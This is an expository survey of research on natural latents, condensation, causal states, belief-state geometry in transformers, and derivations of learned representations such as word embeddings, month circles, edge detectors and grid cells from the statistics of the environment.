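P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, meaning that early rolls help predict later ones only by giving evidence about the bias. They don't improve the predictions of someone who already knows the bias.

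The second condition is *redundancy*. A variable R is redundant if anyone can calculate it from either observable alone:

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant in this sense, because any small patch of the frame reveals it.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Each region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region provide no information about those in a distant one.

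Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once L is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about R that remains when only one observable is known.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. The proof takes only a few lines when both conditions hold exactly. Suppose that L is a mediator, so the observables X₁ and X₂ are independent once L is known, and that R is redundant, so it can be calculated from either observable with the same result. Given L, anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂. R can be calculated from both, so it must be independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, because observing any other variable gives you information about its value. Each value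 of L therefore goes with a single value of R.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows L is at most

H(R | L) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med and ε_red are the mediation and redundancy errors.

It follows that a natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* illustrates this with 2,000 rolls of a die. The die's bias is the smallest summary of the first 1,000 rolls that contains everything relevant to the second 1,000. It is also the largest piece of information that someone could calculate from either batch alone. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same observables, each can work out the other's.

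### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell test the theorem on a coin of unknown bias. Before flipping it, Carol considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once it is known. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median. Given only the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first median is about 0.058 bits. A rough calculation explains this figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the first median is seriously in doubt only when the bias is in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. The uncertainty is roughly one bit inside that band and almost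 zero outside it.

With a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, the theorem gives a bound of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the coin's bias therefore lacks at most 0.12 bits about the median. This bound is looser than necessary. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only the second batch contributes an error, and the bound can be lowered to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

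But the median is not a natural latent, because it is a poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only about 0.9 of them. Batches from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and from one that lands heads 90% of the time nearly always have the same median, but they lead to very different predictions.

Carol could do better by sorting the first batch's proportion of heads into ten equal bands. The band accounts for about 2.9 of the 3.9 shared bits, but someone who saw only the second batch would have roughly 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the band. Finer bands would improve mediation but worsen redundancy, so the natural latent is approximate even in a textbook case.

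### When translation is guaranteed

Alice wants a guarantee that someone could work out her latent variable from Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

To prove one direction, suppose Alice's variable is a natural latent. It is then redundant. Bob's variable is a mediator, and a mediator determines every redundant variable, so Bob's variable determines Alice's.

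For the other direction, suppose Alice has the guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable. It trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. The guarantee then means that X₁ alone determines Alice's variable. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too. Alice's variable is therefore redundant, and since she uses it to explain the connection between the observables, it is also a mediator.

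The guarantee works in only one direction unless Bob's variable is also a natural latent. If Bob tracks both the temperature and one molecule's position, his records include Alice's temperature, but her temperature doesn't reveal where the molecule is.

This partly solves Quine's problem. Models that make identical predictions can still differ, but where a natural latent exists, every variable that fully explains the connection between the observables contains it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts will last. If a concept is a natural latent for two parts of the world, people can recover it from any later theory that explains how those parts are connected, just as physicists can recover Newtonian gravity from general relativity.

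### Conditions and limits

Natural latents don't always exist. For two observables, an exact one exists only if some fact can be read with certainty from either of them and they are independent once that fact is known. Many ordinary relationships don't meet this condition, including the earlier example of a friend who misreports a fair coin toss one time in ten. Only a constant can be read with certainty from both the toss and the report, and using a constant as the latent leaves all 0.53 bits they share unexplained. Using the toss as the latent explains all of them, but someone who hears only the report is still uncertain about the toss by 0.47 bits.

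Good natural latents are more likely to exist in systems where some things change slowly and everything else changes fast. Over a suitable period, the slow part of the system's state stays almost the same while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled, so the slow part is an approximate natural latent between the beginning and the end of the period. A sealed gas fits this description well, but nobody has measured how much of the world fits it as well as a gas does. The theorem therefore supports the second step towards a compact theory, that the environment fixes the best summaries, only for environments where good natural latents exist.

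The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that they divide the world into the same two observables. The two particles show how much can depend on that division. Bob's latent variable also has to explain the whole connection between the observables, and a neural network may not contain any single variable that does this. (Other theorems, known as identifiability results, deal with when equally accurate models must share their internal variables.)

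Some familiar concepts don't obviously fit the redundancy condition. One reader of the 2023 review asked about the number three, using the example of a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor of their room. Observing just one of these objects isn't enough to tell that there are three. One could make "three" redundant by treating whole collections as the observables, but then the person choosing the observables has already supplied most of the concept.

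Even a guaranteed translation may be impossible to carry out in practice, and no theorem about natural latents establishes that translating is fairly easy. Suppose that Alice's model stores two large prime numbers and Bob's stores their product. Each record determines the other, so they are equivalent in information theory. Alice's primes can be multiplied almost instantly, but recovering them from Bob's product could take an ordinary computer impractically long. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this problem in 2023 with a similar example from cryptography. They pointed out that when people say two minds share a concept, they usually mean that translating between the two versions is fairly easy.

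The theorem doesn't show that learners will use natural latents either. Wentworth and Lorell argue for this informally. A system whose predictions must pass through a narrow internal channel should tend to use the smallest mediator, and one that must keep working after losing any one of its inputs should tend to use the largest redundant variable. A natural latent is both, so either constraint should favour it. These expectations are sensible, but they depend on the learner facing such constraints, and a network with plenty of spare capacity is under less pressure to use the smallest mediator.

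The theorems also work best with few observables, because the error bound grows with their number. Treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate observables gives a poor bound, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls into two batches of 500. Grouping is easy for a die because all the rolls are alike, but in a complicated environment somebody has to decide how to group the observables.

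### A failed proof and its replacement

In the natural latents described above, which Wentworth and Lorell call *deterministic*, each observable determines the latent almost completely. A looser version, called *stochastic*, lets the latent contain extra randomness, as long as someone who has seen one observable would learn almost nothing more about the latent from the other.

One reader illustrated the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents with a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goosebumps, both depending on whether the temperature is above or below the same threshold. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, and once you know the temperature, seeing one doesn't help you predict the other. The exact temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, even though you can't work it out from the mirror or your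 skin. The deterministic natural latent is whether the temperature is above or below the threshold.

Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, because a researcher only has to find three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Deterministic latents give cleaner theorems, but in April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of a similar size. They posted their own proof that August, titled *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists".

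Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, describe working through the proof to try to improve it and finding a fatal flaw after about 20 hours. One step was supposed to increase the error by no more than a small multiple, but in some cases the increase had no limit.

In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell explained that this proof had let them use the strict definition in their translation theorem without losing generality. They later added a note that the question was open again. The theorem was unaffected, because its proof uses only the strict definition, but they could no longer be sure that this definition left out nothing important.

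Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true. They searched by computer for cases in which the best deterministic latent was much worse than the best stochastic one. With two observables that could each take two values, the largest ratio they found between the total errors of the two latents was about 1.82. A long search with three values each found no ratio that was reliably larger. They couldn't find a general proof, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two.

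Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell produced a proof after about a month of work with language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that the best deterministic latent has at most 1,771 times the total error of any stochastic one, however many values the two observables can take. The proof also settled a formal statement of the conjecture that another researcher had already written independently. Contributors soon reduced the factor to 698 and then to 96. One of them also showed that it can't be lower than 1.948, so the earlier searches had missed the worst cases. A further proof covers any number of observables, with a factor that depends on that number.

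The result restores the missing assurance, but the error it allows is almost 100 times that of the stochastic latent. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the proof guarantees a deterministic one with an error below 0.1 bits, which may be good enough. If the stochastic error is 0.01 bits, the deterministic error could be almost one bit, about as bad as missing the answer to a yes-or-no question.

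Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, found that a stronger version of the conjecture is false. In that version, some deterministic latent always mediates at least as well as the stochastic one, and its redundancy error is at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's. A counterexample uses the coin and the friend again, with a latent that reveals the toss at random one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. This latent has a redundancy error of about 0.005 bits and mediates very slightly better than a constant does. But any deterministic latent that mediates at least as well has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, 100 times as large. This ratio grows without limit as the latent reveals the toss more rarely.

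The Lean proof is so unwieldy that Lorell declined to write it out in prose. It establishes that the conjecture is true but gives little idea why. One participant expected a proof with a factor close to the true one to reveal more about the problem's structure. Another, who had used a lot of computing power on the problem, did not consider it especially important for the wider study of natural abstractions.

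### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but people have many overlapping concepts. For example, someone who knows about both dogs and animals in general doesn't store everything about animals twice. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, covers whole systems of concepts.

Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook that has a tag for any of them. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches. One notebook for each question would be wasteful, because the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics would both have to explain differential equations. Putting that explanation in a third notebook with both tags is better. *Condensation and Relevance* contrasts this with ordinary compression,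 which encodes all the information together, so a reader may have to decompress everything to answer one simple question.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small case in which a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from the two words for that topic ("cat" and "dog", or "hammer" and "saw"). The topic takes one bit to record, and so does each word once the topic is known.

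| The visitor asks about | Fewest bits possible | Bits fetched if each word has its own notebook | Bits fetched if the topic has a shared notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two words | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 |

With separate notebooks, the clerk fetches the topic again for every word. Putting the topic in a shared notebook lets the clerk answer every question by fetching the minimum number of bits, which Eisenstat calls a *perfect condensation*. This also requires the right tags. If the topic notebook had tags for only the second and third words, the notebook for the first word would need its own copy of the topic, and a question about the first two words would again require four bits.

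Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same material must largely agree. For any set of tags, the notebooks with at least those tags, taken together, contain the same information in both condensations. A weaker version of the theorem covers condensations that are only nearly perfect.

Perfect condensation is possible only if a reader could reconstruct each notebook from the answer to any one question on its tags, just as they could reconstruct the topic from any one of the words. This is the redundancy condition again. A natural latent corresponds to the simplest case, in which one shared notebook contains everything the observables have in common. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Condensation also keeps notebooks for details that concern only one question, which Wentworth's theory leaves out.

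Some material has no perfect condensation, or even a nearly perfect one. An example is a pair of fair coin tosses and a card recording whether they match. Each of these three items contains one bit, any two contain two bits, and all three together also contain two, because any two determine the third. For every question to be answered using the minimum number of bits, the notebook shared by all three items would have to contain minus one bit, which is impossible. Relationships that appear only when several things are considered together are a problem for both condensation and natural latents.

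Demski also notes that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, so the clerk can follow any instructions instantly, however complicated. The theorems also depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on the clerk fetching everything with a matching tag. Demski finds these assumptions hard to justify except by the results they lead to.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and would prefer to explain how observers come to agree without assuming that the world has one correct description. Eisenstat's mathematics still gives conditions under which there is one correct way to organise the answers to a fixed list of questions. The observer influences the result through the choice of questions. The two players in Harwood's board game would ask different questions about the same squares, one about the halves and the other about the centre,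 so they could end up with different notebooks without contradicting the theorem.

Eisenstat's paper explains how to recognise a good set of concepts but not how to find one. Kirchner used the condensation score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models. One was a sparse autoencoder, which finds features that are usually switched off. Another was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the network's activity varies most. In artificial data with seven known shared concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did better than principal component analysis on the openings of children's stories.

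On a task in which the model had to remember which of 50 words it had seen, principal component analysis easily beat the autoencoder, the opposite of what Kirchner had expected. The shared concept was a choice among all 50 words. The autoencoder used its limited number of features to represent a few individual words, while principal component analysis divided the whole list into broad groups. The score therefore seems to measure whether a method suits the structure of the concepts in the data. Kirchner had not yet tested the theorem's main prediction, that two systems with good scores would find the same concepts.

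*Research Directions in Condensation* names two main directions of current work on the theory. One is the study of almost perfect condensations. The other is an algorithmic version of the theory, which measures the length of descriptions of a particular dataset and doesn't need probabilities.

### From variables to laws and details

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold and lists what the study of physical systems still lacks. Existing methods can find a summary of a whole system and sometimes divide that summary into parts, for instance by describing an electronic circuit as separate wires and transistors. To do this, the researcher looks for components of the summary that are natural latents for different pieces of the hardware.

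Step 4 of the inference depends on how a network represents these variables, which the theorems can't predict. They treat a temperature in kelvin and its logarithm as equivalent, for example, because each determines the other.

The laws that connect the variables are missing too. Wentworth wants to know whether such laws have general rules of their own, and how to work them out efficiently from the low-level physics.

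The third gap is in getting from the summary back to the details. This is easy for a gas, because anyone who knows the temperature can draw a plausible set of molecular speeds from the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, but most systems are harder. For example, someone might know only that a scene is an oak wood in autumn and want to generate one realistic square metre of it. The edges of that square have to fit the surroundings. But the edges are themselves low-level details, so they have to be generated first, and Wentworth says his group doesn't know how to do that.

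One commenter on the update doubted that this approach would ever yield a useful theory. The commenter compared it to jumping from a few examples straight to a general principle, a habit Francis Bacon criticised in Aristotle's followers. In particular, the commenter thought that natural latents lump together objects, such as a single tree, and categories, such as "tree", although people who study meaning in language treat these as quite different.

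The definition can cover both a particular tree and the category of trees. For a particular tree, the observables could be views of it at different times, and the latent would be whatever stays the same. For the category, the observables could be different trees, and the latent would be what they have in common. But in each case a person has chosen the observables with the answer in mind. A theory that derives concepts from an environment would have to determine the observables without relying on such a choice.

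## Where learned structure has been predicted from the environment

Theorems about natural latents describe what a learner could usefully represent. To find out whether the environment determines what a learner actually represents, researchers have to derive the structure from the data and then look for it inside the learner. They have done this for small transformers, word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and models of vision. Every derivation also relied on facts about the learner, and the more of these a theory needs, the less compact it is.

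### Causal states

The Telephone Theorem treats two messages as interchangeable if they lead to the same forecast. Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since the late 1980s, applies the same idea to the past of any stream of observations. Two pasts count as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that might follow:

past₁ ~ past₂ if and only if P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂)

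*What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls this the causal equivalence principle. Each group of equivalent pasts is a *causal state*.

A simple example is the golden mean process, a random stream of 0s and 1s in which 0 never occurs twice in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 it is always 1. There are 144 possible histories of ten symbols. (Each extra symbol multiplies the number of histories by roughly the golden ratio, 1.618, which explains the name.) But all that a history reveals about the future is in its last symbol, so the process has just two causal states, "the last symbol was 1" and "the last symbol was 0". It spends two thirds of its time in the first and one third in the second, and a predictor therefore has to store

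−⅔ log₂ ⅔ − ⅓ log₂ ⅓ ≈ 0.92 bits

A predictor that stored the last two symbols would need 1.58 bits to distinguish three equally common endings, 11, 01 and 10, and would predict no better.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that the causal states are the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does, and that this summary is unique. The main idea of the proof is that if another summary predicts equally well, any two pasts it groups together must lead to the same predictions, so they belong to the same causal state. The other summary can therefore differ only by splitting causal states, which takes more memory. The one exception, according to *What Is a Macrostate?*, is pasts that have zero probability.

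The causal states depend only on the statistics of the stream and not on who is predicting it, as step 2 of the inference requires. They are not always natural latents. In the golden mean process, for example, someone who saw only the future would still have 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the state. The theorem assumes the best possible forecast of the entire future, however much computation that takes, and does not specify how a physical learner would store the states.

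### Belief states inside transformers

In the golden mean process, a single symbol reveals the current state, but most sources are harder to read. A *hidden Markov model* moves at random among hidden states and emits symbols as it goes, and an observer sees only the symbols. The best the observer can do is to keep a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the *belief state*, and each new symbol x changes it from η to

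η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to each other hidden state, or staying in the same one, while emitting x. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Mess3, the process that researchers have studied most, has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. With the settings in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), it stays in the same state 90% of the time and emits that state's own symbol 85% of the time. An observer who starts with no information and sees an A should give the three states probabilities of 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If the next symbol is another A, the first probability rises to about 97%. If it is a B, the probabilities become roughly 36%, 59% and 5%.

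Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The points for all possible histories of Mess3 form an intricate fractal, which anyone can calculate from the process without training a network. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for this fractal in a small transformer trained only to predict the next symbol. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, to which each layer adds its results. The list had 64 entries in this network. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the flat two-dimensional slice of these 64 dimensions that best matched the predicted belief states, and the fractal appeared in it. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to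 1.

A regression with 64 inputs might find a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the histories, the regression put every point in the middle of the triangle.

Mess3 is an easy case, however. Its belief states and next-symbol probabilities determine each other through a linear formula, so any network that predicts the next symbol well must calculate something very similar to the belief states. A harder test used a process that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that records whether they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. A network that kept only what it needed to predict the next symbol would merge those states.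 Instead, distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's internal representations, while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31%.

The theory did not predict where in the network the belief states would be. For the second process, they were not in any single layer, and the regression found them only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all the layers. The theory did not require a linear form either, since a hand-built transformer predicts this process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. In these experiments, the environment determined which distinctions the network had to keep, while the linear form was an experimental finding about trained transformers.

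Follow-up work in 2025 clarified how much depends on the type of network. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that the predicted geometry appears in transformers and in two older designs that process a text one symbol at a time. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) also predicted details such as how much weight a transformer gives to each earlier symbol. To do this, they had to modify the equations for ideal prediction to allow for the limits of attention, the operation with which a transformer combines information from different positions. They could still derive the details in advance, but only from the environment and the architecture together.

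### Worlds made of parts

Belief states quickly become too large to store. A world with 20 independent parts, each with three hidden states, has about 3.5 billion joint states, and a network would need almost as many dimensions to represent every possible belief about them. Tracking each part separately would take only 40. When the parts are independent, both methods give perfect predictions, so the environment alone doesn't determine which one a network will use.

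Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on a stream that combined five hidden processes. Each of the 432 symbols stood for one combination of the five outputs, but the transformer received only arbitrary labels. The theory predicted that the network's activity would vary in 10 dimensions if it tracked the processes separately and in 242 if it tracked them jointly. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, whereas joint tracking would have required 135. Larger networks, which had enough room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

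Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the symbols at random, so that tracking the processes separately no longer gave the best predictions. The networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded later only if there was a lot of noise. For part of their training, then, the networks had a simpler structure than they needed for the best predictions. A theory that derived their structure from the environment would also need to include this bias toward representing the processes separately. But the bias can be stated as a short rule, and older network designs showed it too, though less clearly.

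Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the method to two simulated agents that respond to each other's actions. A transformer trained on the record of their interaction represented its beliefs about each agent in a separate subspace, and a linear fit to these beliefs had an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different history, the network's predictions closed about 98% of the gap to the ideal prediction for the altered belief. This is stronger evidence than a good fit because it shows that the network uses the representation. The replacement did not work this way for every process they tried.

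They also proved that any joint stream can be described as the product of two agents in feedback, so the statistics always allow a division into agents, even where none exist. Counting dimensions helps show when a division is useful, but someone has to propose the division first.

### From artificial sequences to language models

Regression can also recover belief states from a network that has learned nothing. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.78 and 0.93. Regression did about as well on an untrained transformer with random weights, and on a list of the last four symbols. This makes sense because the correct belief depends mostly on recent symbols, and even a random network carries information about those. A high R² is therefore weak evidence by itself, but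 this result doesn't refute the 2024 experiment, in which the fit improved greatly with training.

Most of these experiments used tiny networks trained on the process under study. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tested six openly available language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of the hidden Markov models for the study, so the language models' training data was unlikely to include them. By the last 5,000 letters, the researchers could read the belief states from the language models' activity with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they altered the part of the activity that represented the belief state, the language models' predictions changed accordingly.

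The models' predictions were less impressive, with the largest model typically doing about as well as a simple program that looks only at the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found better information about the next letter inside the networks than in their output, so a model can contain a good belief state without fully using it. The researchers had also chosen processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often language models form such representations in general.

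This is the closest that belief-state research has come to a frontier model, but the gap is still wide. The letters came from known processes with a few hidden states, while nobody can calculate the correct belief states for ordinary text. Researchers can search a language model for triangles and similar shapes without knowing the correct belief states, but such shapes can also arise by accident. In the search reported in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), only one candidate passed both a test of prediction and a test of intervention.

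### A formula for word embeddings

A second line of work included natural language in its data but used a much simpler learner. Word2vec, a program from 2013, gives each word a list of perhaps 200 numbers and adjusts the lists so that words which often appear near each other get similar ones. If you take the numbers for "king", subtract those for "man" and add those for "woman", the result is usually close to the numbers for "queen".

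Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, derived these numbers from statistics of the text. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear near each other. Leaving out some adjustable weights, the important quantity is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) ÷ ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

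The measure of co-occurrence is 0 for two words that appear together as often as chance would predict, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. The values for all pairs of words form a table. The *eigenvectors* of this table are patterns of scores across the vocabulary, and each pattern has an eigenvalue that measures how much of the table the pattern explains. According to the theory, a network that gives each word 200 numbers will learn the 200 patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and a word's numbers will be its scores on these patterns, each multiplied by the square root of the pattern's eigenvalue.

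The theory also predicts the order of learning. A pattern with eigenvalue λ appears after a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²), where s is its small initial strength, so the patterns with the largest eigenvalues appear first. For Wikipedia, the first three correspond roughly to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth, the patterns no longer have any obvious meaning.

Karkada and colleagues compared word2vec with their theory on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, using analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" and people's ratings of how closely two words are related.

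| Source of the word embeddings | Analogies completed correctly | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| The simplified version of word2vec that the theory describes | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| Direct calculation from the table M, with no training | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Direct calculation from an older table, with negative entries set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| Direct calculation from the older table | 8.4% | 0.448 |

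The direct calculation from M derives the embeddings from the text's statistics, and it almost matches the trained program. A compact theory of concepts should be able to do this, using a one-line rule and a large table of content from the environment.

The last row shows how much the rule depends on the learner. The older table holds the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ, and researchers have known since 2014 that word2vec would reproduce it if each word had enough numbers. It comes from the same text as M and nearly matches it for most pairs, but its entries are hugely negative for words that hardly ever appear together. With only 200 numbers per word, a direct calculation wastes most of them on these pairs. Training avoids this because it starts from small numbers and never gets near the extreme values. Karkada and colleagues therefore had to know how the program measures its errors and how training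 proceeds, as well as what was in the text, to derive the right table.

Other papers have explained why the analogies work. In the model of *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, which determine which words appear together. The model reproduces the arithmetic with "king" and "queen", and also the finding that it still works when all sentences containing both words are removed from the training text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a similar analysis to predicting the next word, the task language models are trained on.

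### Why the months form a circle

Inside many language models, the twelve months lie on a circle in the right order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived this from a symmetry in text. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them, so "March" and "April" are related in much the same way as "September" and "October". The eigenvectors of any table with this symmetry are waves that go round the year a whole number of times. If x is a month's position in the year, on a scale from −1 to 1, its coordinates are, apart from a common factor,

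a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

where aₙ = √(2σ ÷ (1 + σ²π²n²))

and σ describes how slowly the connection between two months fades as the time between them grows. The first two coordinates put the months on a circle. The later ones add smaller ripples. If σ is 1, for example, the second wave is about half as large as the first and the third about a third as large. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives them an open curve with ripples.

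Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from Wikipedia, not from a network, and compared the predicted shapes with two sets of representations. The first was word embeddings, which they calculated from the table M instead of training, so the match mainly shows that the symmetry describes Wikipedia well. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model that Google released in 2024, was the more independent test, and its representations of months and years also had the predicted shapes. The formula predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute size.

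The departures from the predicted shapes reflect both what people write about and how the learner processes text. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has unusually many articles. Gemma splits years into separate digits, so it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 as more alike than the theory predicts. Its strongest pattern for American states separates two-word names, such as New York, from one-word names, and the researchers left this pattern out of the comparison.

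They also deleted from the statistics every co-occurrence of two months. The months still formed a circle, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for instance, appears more often with "December" than with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order, but a list of number words was not. Many separate words thus carry information about the same latent variable, the time of year, much as the redundancy condition for natural latents requires. This redundancy makes the learned structure hard to disturb.

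The theory would explain only a small part of a frontier model's internal structure. It covers words that differ along a scale, such as time or place, once a person has chosen the words and the scale. It doesn't cover nested categories or the way a language model adjusts a word's representation to its context. For example, word embeddings handle "May" badly because it is also a verb, while Gemma's later layers separate the two meanings.

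### Edges in natural images

The best-known older success comes from vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to a bar or edge at a particular place and angle. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that such detectors follow from the statistics of natural scenes, together with one assumption about the brain. They looked for a set of patterns φᵢ that could be added together in different amounts aᵢ to reproduce any small patch of a photograph, and chose the patterns and amounts to minimise

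Σ (patch − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term measures the error in reproducing the patch. The second is a penalty that grows with the amounts used, so it favours descriptions that leave most patterns unused, which is the assumption behind *sparse coding*. The best patterns were short edges and bars at various places, angles and sizes, much like those the cells detect.

Principal component analysis, which has no such penalty, finds waves that stretch across the whole patch in the same photographs. This is because the relationship between two pixels depends mainly on the distance between them, the same property that puts the months on a circle. The edges therefore come from both the photographs and the sparseness penalty, and nobody could have derived them from the photographs alone.

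Olshausen and Field already knew about the cells, so they explained a known result rather than predicting a new one. Later evidence has strengthened their account, because networks trained to classify photographs also tend to develop edge detectors in their first layer, even though their designers do not build in a preference for sparseness. There is no comparable derivation for the later layers, which represent things like wheels and faces, so sparse coding covers only the first step of what a modern image model does.

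### The dispute over grid cells

A rat can find its way home in the dark by keeping track of its own movements, an ability called *path integration*. In 2005, researchers discovered cells in the rat's brain, called *grid cells*, that may be involved. Each one fires whenever the rat is at any corner of an imaginary triangular grid covering the floor. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) describes a hand-built network that has cells like these and performs path integration accurately.

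From 2018, several groups trained networks to track a simulated animal's position and found grid-like cells in them. Brains and artificial networks had apparently found the same solution independently, which seemed to be a striking case of the environment and the task determining internal structure. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, even reported grid-like behaviour in networks with non-spatial tasks, although their navigating networks produced grid cells only with suitable training settings.

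Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete examined those settings in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks. Nearly all of them learned path integration, but only about a tenth had any grid-like cells. Whether these cells appeared depended largely on the output the network was trained to produce. The networks that developed them had to reproduce the activity of simulated *place cells*, each of which responds to one location, and the designers had surrounded that location with a ring where the cell's activity was suppressed. The width they chose also set the spacing of the grid. With more realistic place cells, the grids disappeared. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete concluded that the designers' choices explained the grid cells better than the task did.

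Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues, who had trained some of the original networks, replied that their theory already explained which networks would develop grids. In an open room, the similarity between the place-cell activity at two points depends only on the distance between them, so the best patterns are waves, as with the months. The suppressed ring favours one wavelength. If the network's activity also can't be negative, the best combination is three waves at 60° to one another, whose peaks form a triangular grid. On this account, a network without the ring or the constraint against negative activity should often lack grid cells, as Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete had found.

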